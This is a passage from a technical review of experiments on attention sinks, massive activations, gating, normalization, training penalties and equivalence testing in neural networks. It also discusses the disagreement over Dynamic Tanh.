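The second part is ordinary attention, with queries Q, keys K, values V and d channels per head. G is a small learned function of the current token's hidden state x, and the sigmoid maps its output to a number between 0 and 1. When that number is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

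They applied both changes to OPT-125m, a small model that predicts the next token. In their main results, clipped softmax lowered the largest value from 340 to 63, but kurtosis rose from 1,778 to 19,728 and perplexity worsened from 15.84 to 16.29. The largest value can fall while kurtosis rises because kurtosis doesn't depend on absolute size. If the largest value shrinks fivefold and typical values shrink even more, the largest value is greater relative to the rest than before.

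But the two arms differed in more than softmax. Only the clipped networks had weight decay (a steady shrinking of weights during training) on the learned scales of their normalization layers. An appendix reports the missing combinations of softmax and weight decay.

| Attention | Weight decay on normalization scales | Perplexity | Largest value | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 |
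| Gated | No | 15.50 | 36 | 59 |
| Softmax | Yes | 15.96 | 88 | 2,080 |
| Clipped softmax | Yes | 16.29 | 63 | 19,728 |
| Gated | Yes | 15.55 | 8.7 | 19 |

When both the clipped and ordinary networks were trained with weight decay, clipping lowered the largest value only from 88 to 63, and the standard deviation between the two ordinary networks was 32. Most of the apparent reduction therefore came from the weight decay, but the rise in kurtosis remained. After quantization to 8 bits, perplexity was similar with clipping (37.2) and without it (39.5), so neither measure predicted the practical result that Bondarenko and colleagues cared about.

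Gating reduced the largest value about tenfold and weight decay reduced it about fourfold, each with or without the other. Each effect is therefore visible when tested alone, unlike the effects of softmax-1 and OrthoAdam on the first token.

The main results for the vision transformer have the same problem. The value is 359 with ordinary softmax and 74 with clipped softmax, but the clipped networks also had an extra normalization layer where the image patches enter. Adding that layer to the ordinary network lowers the value to 81. Clipping without the layer lowers it to about 70, so in this model either change alone is enough to produce most of the drop.

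Liao and Monz attribute the failure on OPT to the varying number of tokens each token can attend to. In BERT, every token attends to the whole sequence, but in OPT a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens have more attention weights. With the setting used for OPT, γ = −12/512, clipping removes weights below 2.3%. If a head attends evenly to 20 tokens, each gets 5%, and clipping reduces the total to 55%. With 50 tokens, each gets 2%, and clipping removes all the weights. Liao and Monz adjusted γ to the number of visible tokens, which brought perplexity back to 15.86. The largest value also went back up, to 241, so the repaired version performs well but still has outliers.

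A network with gates may not learn to use them. Bondarenko and colleagues varied how far open the gates were at the start of training. When the gates started almost fully open, the networks developed strong outliers, much as they do with ordinary attention. Starting with the gates almost closed removed the outliers but harmed performance. If a structure persists in a network with a gate, researchers should check whether the gate ever closes before concluding that the structure has some other cause.

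### Which property of a gate removes the sink

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested gates on a much larger scale. Its main comparison used models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. These are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each feed-forward block contains many small networks and each token passes through only a few of them, so about 2.5 billion parameters process each token.

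They varied where the gate acts, what it depends on and how far it can close. In the table, the "current token" is the token whose hidden state the head is updating. The last column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over all layers.

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On head output, one value per channel, from current token | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
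| On head output, one value per head, from current token | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| On head output, same values for all heads, from current token | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On value vectors, from the token being attended to | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| On head output, same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| On head output, from current token, never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The gate that never falls below 0.5 is the closest match to the most successful one. It has the same parameters, position and input, and it also multiplies the output, but can at most halve it. With this gate, the first token still received 45.1% of the attention. So neither the extra parameters nor the extra multiplication removes the sink, and a gate has to be able to close to do so. The gate with the same setting for every input also left most of the sink. It can close, but a head can't use it to contribute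 at one token and not at the next.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the gate improved perplexity because it added 201 million parameters. Adding the same number of parameters as extra query heads gave a perplexity of 5.953, while a version of the gate with one value per head reached 5.792 and added only 1.6 million parameters.

They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token, on 3.5 trillion tokens. They narrowed the gated model's feed-forward blocks to keep both models the same size. The gated model had no attention sink and a perplexity of 6.130, compared with 6.180 for the model without the gate. This largely answers the concern that a gate only delays the sink.

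The two models differ more in performance at longer contexts. After further training on sequences of 32,000 tokens, the ordinary model scored 79.5 and the gated one 79.8 at that length on RULER, a test of using information in long texts. Qiu and colleagues then extended the context to 128,000 tokens by altering how the models encode position. At that length the ordinary model scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the altered encoding. This is plausible, but the gate changes more than the sink, so the comparison can't establish that the sink caused the ordinary model's lower score.

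#### The same extra key, inside and outside the softmax

An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, built an even closer control. In Sun, Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, the massive activations disappeared when attention received an extra learned key and value, which act like an additional token. These add a learned vector to the head's output, by an amount that depends on the query, and take attention weight away from the real tokens.

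An and colleagues trained one GPT-2 for each of five kinds of attention. Two of these use an extra key to calculate how much of a learned vector to add, and differ only in whether the extra key takes attention weight from the real tokens. The model developed outliers when the real tokens' weights still summed to one, but not when the extra key took some of that weight. Adding a constant vector to the output also left the outliers in place, while multiplying the output by a learned factor that depends on the input prevented them.

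Sun, Chen and colleagues had described massive activations as biases, constants that the network adds. An and colleagues' comparison suggests that the added constant was not the part of the change that mattered. The comparison used only one network per version, but each network clearly either had the outliers or lacked them.

#### A disagreement about gates on the values

In the Qiu table, a gate on the value vectors removed only about a third of the attention to the first token. Bu, Zhong and colleagues report in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (2025) that a gate computed from the value vector itself works much better. They argue that once a token receives much of the attention, training shrinks its value vector so that it does not disturb the output, and the token can then take even more spare attention with little effect on the output.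 A gate that closes on this token also blocks the gradient that shrinks its value vector, which should break this feedback loop.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained gates of the same form in language models with 10 million to 350 million parameters and found that they leave the sink in place, while a mechanism that depends on the query removes it. Wang used three seeds per arm and gave every arm at a given model size the same data in the same order.

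Wang's result fits better with how such a gate works. A gate computed from a token's value vector has the same setting for every later token that attends to it. If the gate closes on the first token, that token contributes nothing, which makes it an ideal sink. The gate may well stop the value vector from shrinking, but a head that should be active at only some positions still needs somewhere to send its spare attention at the others.

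Wang also tried gating the attention weights and rescaling them to sum to one. Training left the gate almost fully open, and the gate brought no benefit, as one would expect if the fixed total is the problem.

### Gates and normalization in 7-billion-parameter models

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested both kinds of change in one training setup. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, using the Llama design with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 4,096 channels.

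| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate per channel, from current hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate per head, from current hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate for all heads, from current hidden state | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Gate per channel, fixed after training | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Gate from the token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
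| Gate from the token's initial embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |

The gates that depend on the current hidden state nearly eliminate the sinks if each head has its own gate. Gates that depend on a token's position or initial embedding instead are much less effective, because neither contains what the earlier layers have computed about the context. These results closely match those for the mixture-of-experts models, although the architecture, data and laboratory were different.

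The two figures are close only by coincidence, however. Qiu and colleagues' 46.7% is the average share of attention that goes to the first token, while the 46.0% here is a sink ratio, which counts heads. Su and colleagues complain that gating studies have no standard measure of how far a sink has been removed. The share of attention on the first token can also start much lower in a small model. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a gate reduced it from 8.4% to 1.3% in Pythia-410M.

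Sun and colleagues report one network per recipe, so small differences in the table mean little. Ordinary training settings also affect both measures. Halving the learning rate lowered the sink ratio to 31.8%, and doubling the number of training tokens raised it to 63.3% while lowering the largest activation to 1,848. The fixed gate changed the largest activation by no more than doubling the tokens did, so that change may have nothing to do with gating. The fall in the sink ratio to 4.5% is much harder to attribute to something else, because the lowest ratio from any change to the learning rate, weight decay, Adam's averaging or training length was 18.6%, in a network whose perplexity had risen to 11.8.

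### Pulling the two structures apart

A gate that depends on the hidden state reduces both sinks and massive activations, so it can't show whether one requires the other. *Sandwich normalization* is more selective. It normalizes a block's output as well as its input, so the new hidden state is h + norm(F(norm(h))) instead of h + F(norm(h)). With 4,096 channels and a learned scale of 1, no value in a normalized vector can exceed 64, so a single early block can't write a value in the thousands. Reaching 520 takes at least nine blocks adding to the same channel, or a larger learned scale.

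The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, still above the usual threshold of 100 for a massive activation, while the sink ratio barely changed. In the version that normalizes inputs only for the queries and keys, the largest activation fell below the threshold, to 92, but the sink ratio was still 42.0%. Replacing normalization with Dynamic Tanh, which acts on each channel separately, also left small activations and strong sinks.

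The results from these networks contradict one step of Bondarenko and colleagues' argument. If heads needed huge values in the hidden state to ignore the context, limiting those values should have weakened the sinks. Park and colleagues' Muon-trained model had already shown that sinks don't need outliers in particular channels, but its first token's hidden-state vector could still have been extremely long. Sandwich normalization limits how much each block can lengthen that vector. The rest of the argument may still hold for the standard design, in which a huge value is an easy way to make one token stand out.

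Attention sinks can also shrink while large activations remain. When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions with a long preceding context, the sink ratio fell sharply and the largest activation grew roughly tenfold. Because each structure can shrink without the other, neither is simply a by-product of the other, even though the default recipe produces them together.

#### Changing only the gradients

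If sinks don't need massive activations, something else must explain why the standard recipe produces them at the same tokens. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the answer in the backward pass, the part of training that calculates gradients. The gradient for a token's value vector is the sum of the gradients from all later tokens, each multiplied by the attention that the later token pays to it:

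gradient of vₛ = Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ

If 1,000 later tokens each give half their attention to the first token and their gradients point the same way, the first token's value vector receives 500 times the gradient of a single later token. In the models that Chen and colleagues examined, the gradient at the first token's normalized input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

That gradient then passes back through normalization, which divides it by roughly the size of the hidden state. A first token with a hidden state 100 times as large passes on about a hundredth of the gradient. On this account, a massive activation reduces how much of the gradient that the sink concentrates on one token reaches the earlier layers.

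A change that affects only gradients can distinguish the two explanations. If massive activations are a response to the gradient, reducing it should remove them and leave the sinks intact. This should not happen if heads need massive activations to produce their scores. Chen and colleagues tested this with *V-scale*, a modification of the value vectors that weakens the gradient flowing back through them, and with a control that alters only the backward pass. Both suppressed massive activations and preserved the sinks. The control is important because V-scale also changes what the network computes, which might itself have affected the activations.

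This explanation also fits a puzzling result in Qiu and colleagues' table. The gate on the value vectors lowered the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, almost as far as the best gate did, while the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. This kind of gate scales the gradient reaching a value vector by the same factor as the vector itself. When the gate is nearly closed on the first token, little gradient reaches that token's value vector, however much attention the token receives. Qiu and colleagues did not measure those gradients, so a direct test would be to retrain their model with a gate that scales the values normally but leaves the gradient at full strength. If Chen and colleagues are right, the massive activations should return.

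## Changing the loss or penalising the structure during training

Researchers can also change the quantity that training minimizes. One way is to replace the loss, for example by training an image classifier with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy, and see whether the structure still appears. The other is to keep the loss and add a penalty on the structure itself, so that training minimizes

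L(f) + λ · φ(f)

Here L is the task loss, φ(f) is a number that measures the structure in the network f, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A negative λ rewards the structure. The measure has to vary smoothly with the weights so that training can follow its gradient, which allows kurtosis but rules out a count of heads above a threshold.

A penalty doesn't change the architecture, and researchers can remove it after training. A penalized network that performs well with a low φ is therefore a counterexample within the original class, unlike a network with gated attention. Adding a penalty is also a more direct way to search for counterexamples than changing the seed, because it pushes training towards networks that lack the structure.

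Researchers usually train networks at several values of λ and plot performance against λ. If training always found the exact minimum, a stronger penalty could never raise φ or lower the task loss on the training data. A penalized network that beats the ordinary one must therefore have generalized better to new data, or the penalty must have helped the optimizer. Plotting performance against the measured φ is also useful, since the same λ can have very different effects in different networks. If φ barely changes, a flat performance curve shows only that the penalty was too weak.

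### Class selectivity in image classifiers

Many units in image classifiers respond mostly to one class, such as cats. Ablation studies had given conflicting results on whether these units matter, partly because several units may do the same job. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalised this selectivity during training instead of ablating units. They scored each unit by taking its average response to the class it responds to most, subtracting its average response to the other classes, and dividing by the sum of the two. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. The penalty was the mean score over all layers except the output layer, which has to be selective.

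The experiments used three convolutional networks, trained with 20 seeds at each strength. CIFAR10 is a set of small images in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet is a harder set with more classes.

| Network and dataset | Reduction in selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | none detectable |
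| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 2.5-fold | none detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | about 20-fold | about −2% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 5-fold | −0.5% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 10-fold | about −1% |

In ResNet18, accuracy rose as λ increased to 1, then declined, and fell below the ordinary network's once λ passed about 3.5. By then, mean selectivity had dropped from 0.35 to 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at a strength of 5. So these tasks do not require the usual amount of selectivity in single units. Whether they require a little depends on how large a drop in accuracy is tolerated, since accuracy was a point or two lower at the lowest levels of selectivity.

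#### Hiding from the measure

A network can also lower φ by doing the same computation in a form that φ doesn't measure. Suppose one unit outputs 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and another does the reverse. Both have a selectivity of 1. Training could replace them with one unit that outputs 0.6 for cats and 0.4 for dogs, and another that does the reverse. Each new unit has a selectivity of 0.2, but the next layer can recover the original cat unit exactly, as three times the first new unit minus twice the second.

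Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the penalty had only mixed the units. First, they compared networks using a distance that ignores any reversible linear mixing of units. Mixing alone should have left penalized networks as close to ordinary networks as to each other, but they were further from the ordinary ones at every penalty strength except the weakest in ResNet18. Second, they searched each layer for the linear combination of units with the highest selectivity, and this maximum fell as the penalty grew.

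The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. This is expected, because the classifier's output is a linear combination of the last hidden layer and must distinguish the classes. The results refute the claim that single units must be selective, but not the broader claim that some combination of units must be. Near the output, that broader claim is almost the same as saying that the network must distinguish the classes.

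### Suppressing a structure for part of training

A structure may be useful while a network learns and unnecessary afterwards. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos, Leavitt and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case in a larger network, ResNet-50, trained on the full ImageNet dataset. Class selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply in the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then receded. Penalizing selectivity in those layers from the start of training made the network significantly worse, but penalizing it from epoch 5 made little difference.

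This revises the earlier result, in which penalties improved a smaller network on an easier dataset. It suggests that it is hard to train a good network with this recipe unless the network passes through a selective stage. The networks penalized from epoch 5 still did well, so the result does not show that classifying images requires selectivity. Ranadive and colleagues call the selective units left at the end of training vestigial.

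#### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) varied the timing more finely. Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to "ugly" and another may link "nests" to "builds". In ordinary training, these heads emerge abruptly as the loss falls steeply, and the model's command of grammar improves soon afterwards.

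The researchers parsed the training text automatically and penalized attention between grammatically linked words. For each linked pair, the penalty was the highest attention weight in any head or layer, so moving the link to another head wouldn't avoid it. They tested grammar with BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The score is how often the model assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, and guessing scores 50%. They also fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language tasks. The table gives averages over three seeds.

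| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps | GLUE, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% | 73% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% | 63% |

Lasting suppression lowered the grammar score by 13 points after 300,000 steps. The average score on GLUE, a test that does not detect this loss of ability, was only one point lower. Both grammar scores have a standard error of 5 points, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

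When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on syntactic attention after 3,000 steps, this attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, and the loss was slightly lower at 100,000 steps. The advantage had gone by 300,000 steps. At around step 6,000, models still under the penalty began to improve in another way, apparently by using more distant words. Removing the penalty during that change produced the worst models on every measure. Removing it well afterwards did less damage, but the abrupt rise in syntactic attention never occurred. An experiment with only one release time could therefore have made temporary suppression look either helpful or very harmful.

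#### Was it the grammar?

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. General disruption to training alone doesn't explain why the grammar score dropped when they suppressed syntactic attention. Rewarding it raised the loss far more than suppressing it did, yet left the grammar score intact.

The harm to grammar could also come from the loss of local attention. Grammatically linked words are often next to each other, so the penalty discourages attention to nearby words, and the suppressed models did attend to them less. A closer control would penalise attention between unlinked words at the same distances. To make the two penalties equally strong, one can choose each λ so that their gradients are equally large relative to the gradient of the task loss. A shared λ may not achieve this, because one measure may run from 0 to 1 and another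 into the millions. If grammar suffered as much under the control, the cause would be the loss of local attention rather than the loss of syntax. The same idea works for class selectivity, where the control would penalise selectivity for random groups of images.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may have affected something entangled with syntactic attention. They also compared 25 BERTs trained with different seeds and found that those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. This could mean that a model needs only a certain amount and that all 25 had more than enough. Even if the penalty worked as intended, three failed runs at one penalty strength would show only that this training setup didn't produce a BERT that was good at grammar without syntactic attention.

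### Penalties on outliers

Penalties have been more successful against the large activations of transformers. *TWEO* (Liang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) divided each value in the hidden states by 3, raised the result to the fourth power, and added the average to the loss with a weight of 0.01. Before averaging, a value of 1.5 becomes 0.06, 3 becomes 1, and 30 becomes 10,000.

In a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the penalty reduced the largest activation during training from 823 to 17 and improved perplexity from 20.04 to 18.68. With 1.6 billion parameters, the largest activation fell from 32,889 to 19 and perplexity from 13.84 to 12.39. These comparisons may overstate the penalty's benefit, because the ordinary training recipe was evidently unstable and a better-tuned one might have done as well. Training collapsed in the ordinary models of the two intermediate sizes, for which Liang and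 colleagues report the best perplexity before the collapse. The image classifiers are a cleaner test. In Swin-S, an image transformer, the penalty reduced the largest activation from 6,402 to 22, while accuracy was 82.7% without it and 82.8% with it, so extreme activations are not required for that task in that architecture.

Liang and colleagues also argue that the data do not cause outliers, because a trained Qwen model produced activations above 1,000 when fed random noise, whereas an untrained copy given real text did not. This test shows that the trained network does not need real text as input to produce outliers, but its weights were still learned from real text. Testing whether the training data matter would require training a network on random data.

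The fourth-power penalty can fall without the hidden state getting any shorter. Spreading one huge value evenly over 4,096 channels keeps the length the same but makes the penalty 4,096 times smaller. The small GPT-2 has 768 channels, so even with no value above 17, a token's hidden state could still have a length of up to 471. To show that the long vector has gone, and not just the spike, a study should report the length of the first token's hidden state next to that of other tokens.

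#### Outliers that move into the weights

Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, trained language models with 1 billion parameters while rounding each layer's inputs to 4 bits and capping the largest ones. This kept outliers out of the inputs, but large values then appeared in the weights instead. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so larger weights can compensate for smaller inputs.

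The move was not apparent from the perplexity, which was 24.3, compared with 23.6 for ordinary training. Rounding the weights to 3 bits revealed it, raising perplexity to 32.6. Large weights tend to increase the kurtosis of a layer's outputs, and adding a penalty on this kurtosis gave a perplexity of 24.1 before the rounding and 26.8 after it. A model trained with only the kurtosis penalty had a perplexity of 23.7, but rounding its activations and weights to 4 bits raised this to 8,720, so large values evidently remained in the inputs.

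Nrusimha and colleagues also penalized outliers in the weights directly. Training became unstable and converged only when the penalty was too weak to have much effect. In their other model, the penalty on the outputs made the weights more even with little increase in perplexity, which shows that the network does not need outlying weights. When a penalty makes training fail, reducing the same structure in a second way can show whether the failure came from losing the structure or from the penalty itself.

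#### A penalty aimed at something else

Contrary to Liang and colleagues, Vemula (2026) concludes in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that massive activations probably serve a function. Vemula gave networks of 160 and 290 million parameters two hidden states per token. The blocks compute in a scratch state and copy results into an answer state, which alone determines the final prediction. If massive activations exist only because one hidden state has to hold both the intermediate work and the answer, the answer state should not develop them.

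It did have a dominant channel, concentrated on the first token. In the larger network, a sixfold stronger penalty on copying made the same channel the largest in 96% of layers, up from 58%, with similar perplexity. But this penalty limits how much the network copies, so large values can remain even if the network doesn't need them. Channel 22 was dominant in both states, and the copying operation starts out as an exact copy, so the answer state may have inherited its outlier from the other state. The values are also modest, with the dominant channel averaging 7 times the median channel in the answer state and 28 times in the ordinary network. In the ordinary network, the channel is no larger at the first token than elsewhere. By the usual definitions, that network has an outlier channel but not a massive activation. Vemula's experiment is evidence that separating the two jobs doesn't remove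 such a channel, but penalizing the channel's size directly would better test whether the network needs it.

### Replacing the loss

Replacing the loss removes the pressure that the original loss creates, without targeting any particular structure. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared nine losses and variants of the standard loss, training eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each. They measured *class separation* in the last hidden layer, which is 1 minus the average distance between representations of images in the same class divided by the average distance between representations of any two images. It is 0 if images of the same class are on average no closer together than any two images, and 1 if all images of the same class have identical representations.

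They also tested how well the features in the last hidden layer transfer to new tasks, by freezing each network and training a linear classifier on those features. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy at identifying models of car.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Accuracy on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% |
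| Cross-entropy with a penalty on large outputs | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% |

Across the losses, ImageNet accuracy varies by less than a percentage point while class separation more than doubles, so high separation is not required for this accuracy. The same is true within a single loss, cosine softmax. Raising its temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6% but increased separation from 0.562 to 0.770 and lowered accuracy on cars from 45.1% to 25.7%.

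Representations in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers were similar under all nine losses, and the differences in transfer mostly vanished when Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the new tasks. A structure in an early layer could easily persist under all nine losses because changing the loss hardly affects those layers.

#### Neural collapse

One structure in the last layer does persist across losses. If training continues after a classifier has fitted every training image, the representations of each class shrink towards a single point, and these points spread out until they are all equally far apart. Researchers first described this *neural collapse* under cross-entropy. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) cites later studies that found it under squared error and other losses, and extends it to networks that predict numbers instead of classes.

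Theory also gives a reason to expect this. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) analyses a simplified model in which training can place each image's last hidden representation anywhere, and proves that every global minimum of squared error is collapsed. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) describes a similar result by Zhou and colleagues for a wide range of losses.

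Class separation can still differ between losses because networks collapse completely only after long training. Complete collapse would give a separation of 1 under every loss, but Kornblith and colleagues chose when to stop training by accuracy on held-out images, and their cross-entropy networks had a separation of only 0.349 even on the training images. These networks classified new images about as well as the squared-error networks. So good classification doesn't require neural collapse, even though collapse appears under every loss in these studies.

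#### When a new loss is a new task

A different loss can also change what the network has to do. For instance, cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities, and a network trained with another loss may classify inputs equally accurately but give worse probabilities. Whether it counts as performing the same task depends on whether the claim was about classification accuracy or probabilities. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by scoring all the networks on one measure, fixed in advance, that suits the claim and isn't simply one of the training losses.

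The problem is worse when the new loss leaves out the cases where the structure is useful. *Induction heads* are attention heads that help a language model copy. If "Ada" was followed by "Lovelace" earlier in the text, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trains a model with a loss that excludes the tokens this kind of copying would predict correctly, which are 31.7% of the training tokens. If induction heads became rare under that loss, this would not show that ordinary language modelling can do without them, because the loss no longer penalises failures to copy. One would also have to test the model on the excluded tokens.

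A good score on those tokens would not show where in the model the copying happens. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) changes the architecture rather than the loss, adding a dedicated copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. On repeated random sequences of 128 tokens in total, these models copied better than ordinary ones but had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15. The added component had taken over the copying, so judging by the number of induction heads would have wrongly suggested that copying had declined.

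## Deciding whether performance was preserved

A network that lacks a structure is a counterexample only if it does the task well enough. Two groups can therefore agree that a change to the recipe removed a structure but disagree about whether the task requires it, as happened with Dynamic Tanh, a replacement for normalization. Both groups found that it shrank the largest activations to a small fraction of their usual size, but one saw no loss of performance and the other saw a large loss.

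A significance test can miss a real difference when there are too few runs, yet papers often treat two recipes as equally good because a test found no difference between them. Under that standard, a harmful change is more likely to pass as harmless when the researcher trains fewer networks. Suppose a researcher trains two networks per arm, the loss has a standard deviation of 0.006 across seeds, and the changed recipe is worse by 0.008 on average. A t-test gives p = 0.31, which is far from significant, but the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.010 better to 0.026 worse, so the change might have done considerable harm.

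### Testing for equivalence

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical test can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. A test can, however, show that the difference is smaller than some limit. This limit, called the *equivalence margin*, is the largest performance difference that will count as no difference. Researchers have to set it before the runs. It corresponds to the tolerance in the definition of "required", with the ordinary recipe's loss used in place of the lowest possible loss.

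The standard procedure is *two one-sided tests*, which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains for biologists. The null hypothesis of one test is that the changed recipe is worse by at least the margin, and that of the other is that it is better by at least the margin. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the recipes count as equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

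For example, suppose the margin is 0.005, each arm has five runs, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.003. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.003 × √(2/5), or about 0.0019. With eight degrees of freedom, the interval extends 1.86 standard errors each way, or about 0.0035. The recipes pass only if the observed gap is below about 0.0015. Even if their true performance is equal, they will pass only a little more than half the time. Ten runs per arm would raise that to about 95%. With three runs per arm and the same standard deviation, the interval would extend 0.0052 each way, so the recipes would fail even if their averages were identical.

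Giving both arms the same data in the same order can reduce the number of runs needed. The researcher can then analyse the difference in loss within each pair of runs, which stays the same if an unlucky order raises both losses by 0.01.

A network that lacks the structure and performs better than the ordinary network also refutes the claim that the task requires the structure, so only the first of the two tests is needed. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication study in psychology, used a one-sided test of this kind because its hypothesis concerned effects in only one direction. A changed recipe that lowers the loss by 0.02 would fail the equivalence test above but easily pass the one-sided test.

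### Choosing the margin

Pain researchers often use a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because patients begin to say they feel slightly better after a change of about that size. A difference in loss has no such everyday meaning, but researchers can convert it into the amount of extra training needed to eliminate it.

When Sun and colleagues doubled the training tokens of their 7-billion-parameter baseline, its perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.5. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so it fell by about 0.061, from 2.313 to 2.251. If each doubling lowers the loss by that much, closing a loss gap of d takes 2^(d/0.061) times as many tokens.

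| Gap in loss | Extra tokens needed to close it |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 76% |
| 0.25 | about 16 times as many more |

Someone who considers 5% more training negligible would choose a margin of about 0.004. This conversion is rough because it comes from two rounded perplexities. It probably understates how much extra training is needed to close large gaps, since each further doubling of training tends to help less. Anyone planning a comparison should measure the effect of longer training with their own recipe.

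When the aim is to check an earlier report of harm, the margin can come from that report. The psychology replication set its margin at the effect size the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. Ruling out an effect that large would show that the original study was too small to reliably detect any effect that does exist, but it wouldn't prove there is none.

### The disagreement over Dynamic Tanh

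Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, multiplies each value in the hidden state by a learned number α and passes the result through tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1. It then applies a learned scale and bias to each channel. Unlike RMSNorm, DyT treats each value separately, so one huge value can't shrink the others.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, introduced DyT and tested it on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens. The loss with DyT was 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm in the two smaller models and the same in the two larger ones. Average scores on 15 language tasks were identical to three decimal places at every size.

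Sun et al. and Qiu et al. later used DyT to study outliers. The first column below describes the model that Sun et al. trained, and the second describes the one that Qiu et al. trained for their work on residual sinks.

| | 7-billion-parameter model | 2-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and channels | 32 and 4,096 | 28 and 2,048 |
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 120 billion |
| Learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
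| Learning rate with DyT | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Largest activation with RMSNorm | 3,818 | 6,000 |
| Largest activation with DyT | 153 | 73 |
| Loss with RMSNorm | 2.31 (perplexity 10.1) | 1.964 (perplexity 7.1) |
| Loss with DyT | 2.30 (perplexity 10.0) | 2.216 (perplexity 9.2) |
| Change in loss | −0.01 | +0.252 |

DyT lowered perplexity by about 1% in the larger model and raised it by 29% in the smaller one. The groups measured loss on different text, so their losses can't be compared directly. These percentage changes are only roughly comparable too, but they disagree by far too much for the difference in text to matter.

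Random variation between seeds doesn't explain it either. Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, trained 1-billion-parameter models with three seeds per arm, and the standard deviations for RMSNorm and DyT were between 0.003 and 0.008. At 0.008, the 90% interval for the gap between two single runs would be about ±0.019.

#### What might explain it

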